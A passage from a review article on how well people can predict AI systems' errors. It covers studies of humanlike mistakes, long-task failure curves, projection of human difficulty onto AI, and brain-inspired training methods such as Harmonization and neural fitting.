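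Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine which words influence one another. Some heads respond mostly to the particular things in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the abstract relation between them, such as north or south. When the researchers switched off the heads that respond to particular things, the models' answers quickly became less human-like. Switching off the others had much less effect.

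Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. For people, the evidence is only behavioral, since nobody can switch off parts of their brains in the same way. But the errors show that a system with non-biological hardware and learning rules can match human mistakes in detail, at least on topics people often write about.

The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% of scenarios right) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched people's answers less closely because they avoided many human errors. A user who expected these models to make the same mistakes as people would underestimate them, which is usually less dangerous than overestimating them.

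On the ARC puzzles, by contrast, stronger models' errors were harder to tell apart from people's. The two results are compatible because LeGris and colleagues compared what the errors looked like, while Studdiford and Lupyan compared how often errors happened on each scenario. As a model improves, it may make fewer of the mistakes that people make, while its remaining mistakes look more like human ones.

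### Failure over long tasks

People and models also differ in how their risk of failure changes over a long task. Mineault and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time to the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk is the same at every moment, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

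where λ is the failure rate. The chance is 80% when λt = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223, and 50% when λt = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the two task lengths:

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

The ratio does not depend on how high the failure rate is. If a system's failure rate falls to a tenth, it can handle tasks ten times as long at either level of success, so the ratio stays at 0.32. A different ratio therefore means the risk changes during the task. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had a ratio of about 0.3, which is close to constant risk. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the ratio fell with GPT-4 because developers greatly expanded the training that follows next-token prediction, which taught models some of the skills people use to get through long tasks.

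A standard curve from reliability engineering shows what the lower ratios imply:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / t₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the risk is constant. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The ratio of 0.2 for recent models corresponds to a k of about 0.70, and the ratio of 0.04 for people to about 0.35. On these curves, the chances of success are:

| Task length | Constant risk | Recent models | People |
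|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% length | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| The 50% length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% length | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |

Suppose a model and a person each complete half of all 16-hour tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the model would succeed more often than the person. On 160-hour tasks, the model would almost always fail, while the person would finish about one in five.

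Mineault and colleagues explain the human curve partly by people's ability to notice and repair their own errors. But the hourly risk of failure can also appear to fall on longer tasks because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a system might have a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one. With equal numbers of each, it would complete 60% of one-hour tasks and about 33% of four-hour tasks, where a constant risk would give 13%. The system never recovers from an error in this example, and nearly all the four-hour tasks it completes are easy. Differences in skill between people could have a similar effect on the human curve, so the ratios alone don't establish that people do better by catching their mistakes.

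### Where jaggedness comes from

In the Spelling Bee results, between 83% and 91% of players found the words "data", "loll" and "acai", but at least 94% of the 39 model configurations missed them. None of the models' final answers broke the rule against using letters from outside the puzzle, and "data" was presumably in their vocabulary. Tuck and Verma suspect that models tend to produce words with typical spelling and omit valid words that look unusual. Most of the configurations were versions of fairly small Qwen models, so stronger models may find these words.

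Cases like this are hard to explain in a large model, because nobody can list all the knowledge the model would need or check whether it has that knowledge. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore trained very small networks on a game in which every correct answer is known.

In each round, the network receives four records, each of which adds an amount to one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters for the prediction. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it as it was. The chances of a low, middling or high total in the next round are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if it is on. To predict these odds, the network must work out the slot 1 total correctly and keep track of whether the switch is on.

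On ordinary sequences, the networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for success. On sequences he built to test them, some predictions were off by about 0.25. That is the entire difference between the two sets of odds, so these predictions were as wrong as if the network had the switch in the opposite position. Some of the test sequences contained eight middling rounds in a row, which happens by chance about once in 65,000 times, so a network could fail on every such run with almost no effect on its average error.

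Tsiokos then tested whether a simple classifier could read the totals from a network's internal activity. It got the slot 1 total right 97% to 98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5% to 10% of the time. Training had preserved little beyond the information needed for the prediction. Even for slot 1, the networks made most of their mistakes near the cutoffs between low, medium and high, where a small error in the total changes the category.

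One might expect that teaching the networks the totals directly would solve the problem, but it solved only part of it:

- When Tsiokos trained networks to output the totals as well, they learned them only approximately. Feeding those totals into the prediction reduced misread categories by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
- The format mattered. When he supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, the networks misread at most 2 of the 24,435 possible boards. When he supplied the same totals as plain numbers, they misread between 10 and 317.
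- Further training could damage what a network already had. Starting from a component that computed the totals perfectly, a single training step on the prediction task made it inexact, unless he blocked that step from changing the component.

A network can therefore hold a piece of knowledge and still fail because the knowledge doesn't reach the prediction, or reaches it in a form that the network uses badly. The models' failure to produce "data" may be an example. Mineault and colleagues attribute jaggedness to missing training data. This game adds to their explanation, because the networks became jagged even though their training data covered the rule completely.

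The networks had only a few dozen units, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models become jagged in the same way. He also could not explain why some failures remained even when a network had the exact totals in the best format.

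## How well can people predict when an AI system will succeed or fail?

People might learn to predict an AI system's mistakes even if they would never make those mistakes themselves. Researchers test this by asking people to forecast an AI system's results and, in the better experiments, other people's results on the same task.

### Watching an AI land a spaceship

The most direct comparison of how well people predict AI and human performance comes from *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 119 students in Zurich first played 30 rounds of lunar lander to learn the game, in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI system and 20 by a human player. Each recording stopped 50% to 75% of the way through, and the students guessed whether the attempt would succeed.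 They could earn money for correct guesses, but they didn't find out during the task which guesses were correct.

The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, so a difference in skill couldn't affect the comparison. But people usually steadied the craft over the center and then descended, while the AI, a neural network that had learned by trial and error, tended to fly outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the middle.

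Some of the students knew who was flying and others didn't. The table shows how often they guessed correctly:

| | AI, successful landings | Human, successful landings | AI, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Students who did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students were worse at predicting the AI in every comparison. The gap was there even when they didn't know whether the AI was flying, so their opinions about AI can't explain it. It probably comes from the AI's different flying style.

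These percentages make the students look better at predicting the AI than they were. Students who knew whether the AI or the human was flying predicted success for 61.6% of the AI's successful landings, but also for 45.8% of its failed ones, a difference of about 16 points. For the human player, the difference was about 36 points. Sixty percent of the landings succeeded, so someone who always guessed "success" would have been right 60% of the time. The students were right about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human.

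The students didn't notice the gap. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many guesses they had got right, the students gave about the same number for the AI as for the human. A supervisor who made the same mistake would see no reason to watch the AI more closely than a human.

The game was hard, and the students landed only 10.5% of their own attempts. Those who landed more often didn't predict any better either, but they thought they did. For every 10 percentage points higher a student's landing rate was, their estimate of their own prediction accuracy was about 2 points higher.

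This is close to a fair test of whether unfamiliar behavior is harder to predict, because the AI and the human performed equally well and the game was new to most of the students. But it covers only one network and one game. The AI's slide also came at the end of the flight, so more of the outcome may have been undecided when the recording stopped. In that case, its landings would have been harder for any forecaster to predict, including a computer, and unfamiliarity might not be the reason.

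### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People who know little about an AI system need some basis for their forecasts, and the obvious one is how hard the task would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study this habit, which they call human projection. People who project assume that what is hard, easy or similar for people is so for an AI system. For difficulty, they write it as:

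perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose 80% of people get a problem wrong but an AI system gets it wrong 20% of the time. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would expect the system to fail about half the time.

Projection also changes what people conclude from a single result. Suppose strong students fail 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak students fail 20% and 90%. A weak student is ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem, but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one. A teacher who sees a student fail an easy problem therefore has good reason to think the student is weak. The same reasoning can mislead people about an AI system whose failures don't match what humans find difficult.

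Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international school test to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. How hard people found a problem had almost no relation to whether ChatGPT got it right. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Forecasts for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. People expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Consistent with projection, a success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one.

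The forecasts about people had errors too. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, so each 10-point increase in difficulty lowers a random person's chance of success by 10 points, but the forecasts fell by only about 7. For ChatGPT, the forecasts fell by about 3 points when they should have barely changed, so people misjudged the effect of difficulty by a similar amount in both cases. But the forecasts about people put the problems in roughly the right order, so they predicted individual results much better than the forecasts about ChatGPT did.

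How much projection misleads people depends on the task and the model. For example, projection would have been a useful guide to GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the Dutch word puzzles, because the model failed more often on the puzzles that people found harder. Similarly, *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether language models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, found that models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. However, the experts were not asked to estimate the models' chances of answering correctly.

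Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about an AI system one task at a time might end up with more accurate beliefs, but could take much longer to form them.

### Presenting AI as a person or as a black box

If people project human traits onto an AI system because it seems human, making it seem less human should help them predict its performance. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with easy and hard math problems. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

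A person who projects fully would struggle to find this policy. After seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, they would conclude that it was better at math and expect it to do better on easy problems too. In the researchers' mathematical model, such a person always ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing.

Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. For one group, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other group, the same AI was a "black box", described without reference to humans.

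Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave all the remaining problems to the AI, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. Fewer people chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. The researchers found signs that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the smaller sample. The evidence that the black box reduces full adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

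The mistake also had a small effect in this experiment. With 20 problems left, the best policy would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything. Using the AI for everything would lose more correct answers if the AI were much worse than people at the easy problems.

### Errors that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on ParentData, a website for parents. Dewey compares a user's question with a list of questions that already have answers checked by people, then shows the answer to the closest match rather than writing its own. When the match is wrong, the user gets good advice about a different question.

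For example, one answer to a question about the best brand of car seat explained where in the car to install the seat, and another recommended a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a human adviser might have made the first mistake. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable.

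They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones, which were the reasonable kind for half of the parents and the strange kind for the other half. Parents who saw the strange ones lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the others did. At the end, 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second used it, so the estimates and the choice of link are firmer evidence.

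A strange mistake would suggest that a human adviser was incompetent, but it was only weak evidence that the chatbot Dewey was, because Dewey matches questions using a different measure of similarity than a person would, and most of its answers were useful. Parents who saw strange mistakes were therefore more likely to give up on a chatbot that usually worked.

A more recent experiment found a weaker reaction to unhumanlike errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers controlled whether each participant saw one, three or five failures, and whether those failures were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

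People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen failures on hard diagrams bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did, so projection may have affected their beliefs without changing their bids much. Further analysis suggested that failures on easy diagrams lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

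The number of errors didn't affect the bids much either. Bids fell from $0.27 after one failure in ten to $0.21 after five. If the tool's chance of success fell from 90% to 50%, the opportunity they were bidding on would be worth $0.20 less. But participants had to write the prompts themselves, so their bids also depended on how well they thought they could do that.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions depend on whether they expected the errors and how clearly they can see the pattern in them. People don't expect failures on the simplest diagrams, but these failures form as obvious a pattern as failures on the most complex ones, which may be why the bids hardly differed.

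### Generalizing from one answer to another

Most users see an AI system handle a few requests and then decide what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this step. They describe it with a human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f)

This is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after the person has seen its answer to another question, x′. The effect of seeing that answer is the change in belief:

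Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

If someone gives a model a 60% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, then sees it fail a chemistry question and lowers the estimate to 45%, Δ is −15 percentage points.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, learns nothing about its arithmetic. To find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the judgments. It could predict fairly well which pairs would have this effect, which means that people's generalizations follow regular patterns.

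These patterns can make a more capable model perform worse in use. In a hypothetical example, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees B solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics, while a user of A will soon learn to give it only arithmetic. If B's user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, B will get 67% right, while A will get 100% right because its user asks only arithmetic questions.

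To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs would match the results of eight language models. For each question the score is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the belief that it will. The number α sets how much a failure matters compared with a success. A user for whom failures are α times as important should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The researchers divided the total by its highest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows four of the eight models:

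| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. People tended to be overconfident about it in the cases where mistakes would be most serious.

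However, the reversal is very small. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average chance of failure that people would have assigned to those questions. A score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance on questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The beliefs are also estimates from BERT, and they assume that the user has seen only one answer. The more important result may be that people would have expected each of these models to succeed on most of the questions it got wrong.

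### Predicting what an AI system will choose

Agents that shop or invest for someone make choices that have no single correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people can predict such choices. In January 2025, they had 300 people make nine economic decisions, such as how much of a sum to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user, and earned a bonus for each prediction close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the averages for five of the decisions:

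| Decision | People's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens that would make it worth waiting 60 days instead of getting 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |
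| A number from 0 to 100 in a contest to guess two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In eight of them, it lay between the two, but only 8% to 20% of the way from the human figure to GPT-4o's. For example, people gave away 27 tokens and GPT-4o gave 49, but the average prediction was less than 5 tokens above the human figure. The exception was the bet on a 35% chance, where people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet much less.

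People also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 tokens more than others expected. The same pattern appeared for a decision that participants hadn't made themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict what human participants would choose. These people projected their own preferences about as strongly as the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. They expected participants to give away 24 tokens and cooperate 56% of the time, and the true averages were 20 tokens and 55%. This fits the idea that people use themselves as a model for both AI systems and other people, and that the model works better for other people because they are more like the person predicting.

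People may understand each other less well than the accurate averages suggest, though. If everyone predicted that others would choose as they themselves did, the average prediction would be exactly right even if most individual predictions were far off. Predictions about giving varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 tokens.

People seem to rely on themselves less when they predict what an AI system knows. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions and estimate both their own scores and those of another person or an AI system. The researchers compared several statistical explanations of the estimates. The best explanation of estimates about other people was that participants started from their own ability and adjusted it. Estimates about AI were explained slightly better by assuming that they didn't depend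 on participants' own ability. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Most people already believe that a computer knows more facts than they do, but they may have little besides their own preferences to help them predict what it would choose.

### Guessing how a program will misread an image

People's intuitions about AI errors can be surprisingly good. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) studied images that cause a vision network to make strange errors. Some are patterns that look meaningless to people but that the network classifies as familiar objects. Others are ordinary pictures with small changes that alter the network's answer.

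In eight experiments with five sets of such images, people could pick out the network's label from among plausible alternatives, even for images that other researchers had described as unrecognizable to people. People could therefore see part of what led the network to its answer, although they wouldn't normally have named the object themselves.

The participants' task was easier than a user's. They chose between labels for images that researchers had already selected because networks responded to them strangely, while a user has to predict when an ordinary image will cause an error. People could be good at guessing which mistake a system will make but poor at guessing when it will make one.

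### Practice and feedback

The students in the lunar lander experiment never learned whether their guesses were right, so they had little chance to improve. In the trivia experiment, two-thirds of the participants saw the other player's true score after each of 16 twelve-question rounds. The researchers had matched the AI systems and human players for accuracy on each topic.

Without feedback, participants expected the AI to score 3 points more than they did, and another person to score only 0.8 points more. Feedback corrected much of this in the first four to six rounds, but the estimates changed little after that. After 16 rounds, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

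Participants found it even harder to learn which topics an AI was good at. They expected an AI's scores on art history, video games, cities and math to rise and fall together more than they expected a person's to. When the weaker AI systems did worse overall than expected, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for math and video games had been too low from the start. After 16 rounds, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together. Someone who has learned how accurate a system is on average may therefore still give it the wrong tasks.

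General experience with AI may not help much either. In one study, He and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more often predicted its choices better. Daily chatbot users may not get feedback on their forecasts, because they rarely make explicit predictions and often can't tell whether an answer was right.

Practice worked better in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which used a question-answering game to study how people learn about a translation system's errors. People who were fluent or intermediate in the language being translated got steadily better at the game, while those with only basic skills struggled. Participants learned most from obvious signs of error, such as missing content or garbled sounds, and had the most difficulty with errors related to the topic. If people need to recognize an error to learn from it,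 practice will help least in subjects they don't know, where they may depend on AI the most.

Telling people directly about a model's weaknesses has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), lessons about a language model's failure patterns made people better at predicting its failures in 10 academic subjects and worse in 4.

### Older models and newer ones

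Most of these results come from systems that are now out of date. Kandul and colleagues tested a small network in 2022, and Kelly and colleagues used early question-answering models in January 2023. The math results are from ChatGPT 3.5, and the strongest model that Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4. The most recent language model in this group is GPT-4o, whose performance participants predicted in January 2025. The diagram experiment is from 2026, but its researchers chose where the errors would occur, so it shows how people react to a pattern of errors, not how well they predict a current model.

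Some of the findings should still hold for newer models. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences, because people with different preferences make different predictions about the same system, and they can't all be right. Newer models' choices could become more similar to the average person's, which would make people's average predictions more accurate even if people still made them the same way. Similarly, people who assume that AI systems struggle with what humans find hard will make better forecasts if newer models fail mostly on those tasks.

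Greater accuracy also makes it easier to forecast a model's results well without being able to tell when it will fail. On the Dutch puzzles that all three people had solved, someone who always predicted success for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been right 95% of the time but missed every failure. To find out whether people can predict such a model's failures, researchers would have to score predictions of failures separately, as Kandul and colleagues did, and collect many more cases because failures are so rare.

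## Does making AI more like the brain make it easier to predict?

If moving away from biology makes AI harder for people to predict, moving back toward it should make AI easier to predict. Researchers have tried or proposed several ways of doing this, and each changes something different:

- **Training on the features people use.** Researchers reward a network for relying on the same parts of an image as people do. The design stays the same, and the change is at the level of algorithm and representation.
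- **Fitting networks to neural recordings.** A network learns to match recorded brain activity while it learns its task. This also aims at the algorithm and representation.
- **Building in brain-like circuits.** Engineers copy the responses or connections of particular cells, which brings the design closer to the brain's physical implementation.
- **Supervising models on human thought processes.** The training data show how people reached an answer as well as the answer itself. This is still mostly a proposal.

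The studies of these methods measured robustness, how well the models predicted brain activity, or how similar their decisions were to people's. None tested how well people could forecast what the altered system would do, so they provide only indirect evidence about predictability.

### Training on the features people use

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, introduced a training method called Harmonization. It uses the maps from ClickMe, the online game in which players highlight the most informative parts of a picture. During training, a program compares the human map with a map of the pixels that most affect the network's decision. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, training minimizes

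classification error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

where λ sets how much the resemblance counts. The program compares the maps at several resolutions and looks only at the regions that matter most. Suppose a network recognizes shovels by the soil around them. Its classification error may be low, but people highlight the blade, so the difference between the maps is large and training pushes the network toward the blade.

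The researchers scored each network's maps on a scale where 100% means the maps match human maps as well as people's maps match each other. The best of 84 ordinary networks reached 38%. Harmonization raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6%, and the transformer's ImageNet accuracy also improved by 4%.

The training directly rewards this resemblance, so a test of something it didn't reward is more informative. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in a more human way than the ordinary one's. But the test compared average accuracy at each level of visibility, so it doesn't show whether people and the network failed on the same pictures.

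Harmonization also made networks better at predicting brain activity. In their 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues found that six harmonized networks predicted the activity of neurons in two monkeys significantly better than the best ordinary network did. They concluded that training methods and data cause much more of the mismatch between networks and the visual cortex than network design does. In a 2025 paper, they reported that harmonized networks also respond to deliberately misleading images more like people do.

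Fel and colleagues expected that making vision models more humanlike would make their behavior easier to predict, but they didn't test this. Their expectation is plausible for some failures. People can guess that a network will fail to recognize a camera when something covers the lens and body, but not that it will fail when the seller's watermark is missing.

### Neural recordings and brain-like circuits

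Researchers usually fit a network to brain activity by adding a second goal to its training. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the method for speech. The researchers play a recording to a person in an fMRI scanner and give the same recording to a trained speech model. An added layer predicts the response in each voxel from the model's activity, and training adjusts both the layer and the model to reduce the error. The researchers make a separate model for each person.

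Engineers can also build biological mechanisms directly into a network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes VOneNets, convolutional networks whose first stage simulates V1, the earliest visual area of the cortex. Its filters stay fixed during training and respond to edges of particular widths and orientations, in proportions that match measurements of real cells. The stage also adds random variation like that of neurons.

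Most tests of these methods measure robustness to small changes in an image. Some changes are random noise, and others are adversarial, meaning that a program searches for the change that most disrupts the network's output. An adversarial change too small for a person to see can make a network label a chihuahua as a microwave. Robustness matters for prediction because people can't foresee a failure when they can't see its cause.

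In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues collected results from four studies:

| Addition to the network | Test images | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| Similarity to 188 neurons in monkey IT | Adversarial changes | 9.6% to 20.9% |
| Prediction of 458 neurons in monkey V1 | Other distortions | 9.0% |
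| Simulated V1 as the first stage | Adversarial changes | 18.1% to 37.1% |

These gains look large partly because they were measured against unprotected networks. The standard protection is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial images to the training data. Mineault and colleagues compared it with brain fitting in a simulation, using a robust network as a stand-in for the brain. They trained a second network on a simple task and then attacked it. Under attack, it scored 45% with ordinary training, 62% when it also had to match the robust network's internal activity, and 68% with adversarial training. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In another simulation, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to that activity, and real brain recordings are noisy.

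The earlier tests may also have overestimated the robustness of the networks with a simulated V1 (VOneNets). Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) wanted to include seven VOneNets in the comparison of vision models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, but the standard set of attacks wouldn't run on them. Many attacks calculate which change to each pixel would most increase the network's error. If something in the network disrupts that calculation, the attack can fail even though harmful changes exist.

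Among the 118 models that could be tested, average similarity to neural activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behavior explained about 7%, and only for the weakest attacks. Some individual tests, particularly those on texture and shape, predicted robustness much better.

*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Pitkow, 2026) describes the benefits of neural recordings as modest so far. The paper uses a simple mathematical model to work out how many ordinary training examples a brain recording can replace. That number depends on how closely the recorded activity relates to the task and how noisy the recordings are.

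### Robust networks that don't judge as people do

Most of the evidence suggests that making networks robust to tiny changes in an image, as people are, does not make them see as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with two areas of the monkey visual cortex and found them no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks.

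Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested human judgments directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust image classifiers and used a program to search for pictures to which two of them confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

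On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with the person. But a classifier with humanlike judgment would have done clearly better than its rivals, and none of the four did.

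A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual by design, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But robustness had clearly not made these networks classify the pictures as people did, and someone who expected a network to give the same answer they would give would often have been wrong.

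### Supervising models on human thought processes

*Cognitive Dark Matter* proposes training models on the mental processes that ordinary text leaves out. For example, someone designing a chess puzzle may notice that a king is already in check, discard the position and start again. The finished puzzle doesn't show any of this, so a model that learns only from finished puzzles gets little practice in checking its work.

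Mineault and colleagues suggest three sources of such data. Researchers could fit mathematical models of thinking to people's behavior and train AI on the models' hidden steps. They could also record where people look or ask them to think aloud. The third option is to record brain activity and behavior together.

Mineault and colleagues argue that the resulting systems would "fail better", in ways people can understand and anticipate. Of all the proposals here, this one aims most directly at predictability, but it has the least evidence. In earlier work, rewarding models for correct intermediate steps improved their mathematical reasoning, and training audio and video models on brain activity improved their performance on tasks involving meaning and social situations. These results don't show whether the models' remaining errors were easier to predict. Mineault and colleagues call the effect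 of their proposal an open empirical question and suggest collecting about 500 hours of data as a first milestone.

Training on people's accounts of their thinking also carries the risk that a model learns to write humanlike reasoning without using it to reach its answers. Its explanations would then encourage people to predict its behavior as they would a person's, even though that behavior had hardly changed. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the chatbot "Morgan" suggests that a humanlike appearance alone can mislead people in this way.

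Researchers can also train networks to make the characteristic mistakes that people and animals make in a task. *Setting up for failure* (2025) describes a way to do this with recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. Experiments rarely produce enough data for this training, so the researchers first built a statistical model of the behavior and used it to generate more examples. The trained networks correctly predicted some general features of neural activity in monkeys. Here, copying the behavior led to a partial resemblance in mechanism. But the method needs a detailed record of human errors on the task, which doesn't exist for most of what people ask AI systems to do.

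### The case for familiar intelligence

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* makes the most general argument for brain-like AI. Humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and they usually handle new situations well and cooperate with one another. If researchers understood how the brain produces these abilities, they could build "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". Mineault and colleagues add that a detailed simulation of a human brain might fail in more humanlike ways, and that people could apply the intuitions they have about each other to it.

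Mineault and colleagues also warn against copying people too faithfully. Humans fight wars, favor their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and a straightforward copy of the brain would reproduce these faults. Even an accurate copy could behave unexpectedly if it had different experiences, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. The researchers therefore recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand what others think.

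Copying only parts of the brain makes an AI system safer in one respect, but it weakens the argument that brain-like AI is easier to predict because people have experience with human beings. Nobody has experience with a mind that sees as people do and understands what people think but lacks most human motives.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made this concern central to his work. In his 2022 essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything it knows during a person's life. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts, and supplies the rewards that shape what the larger part learns to want.

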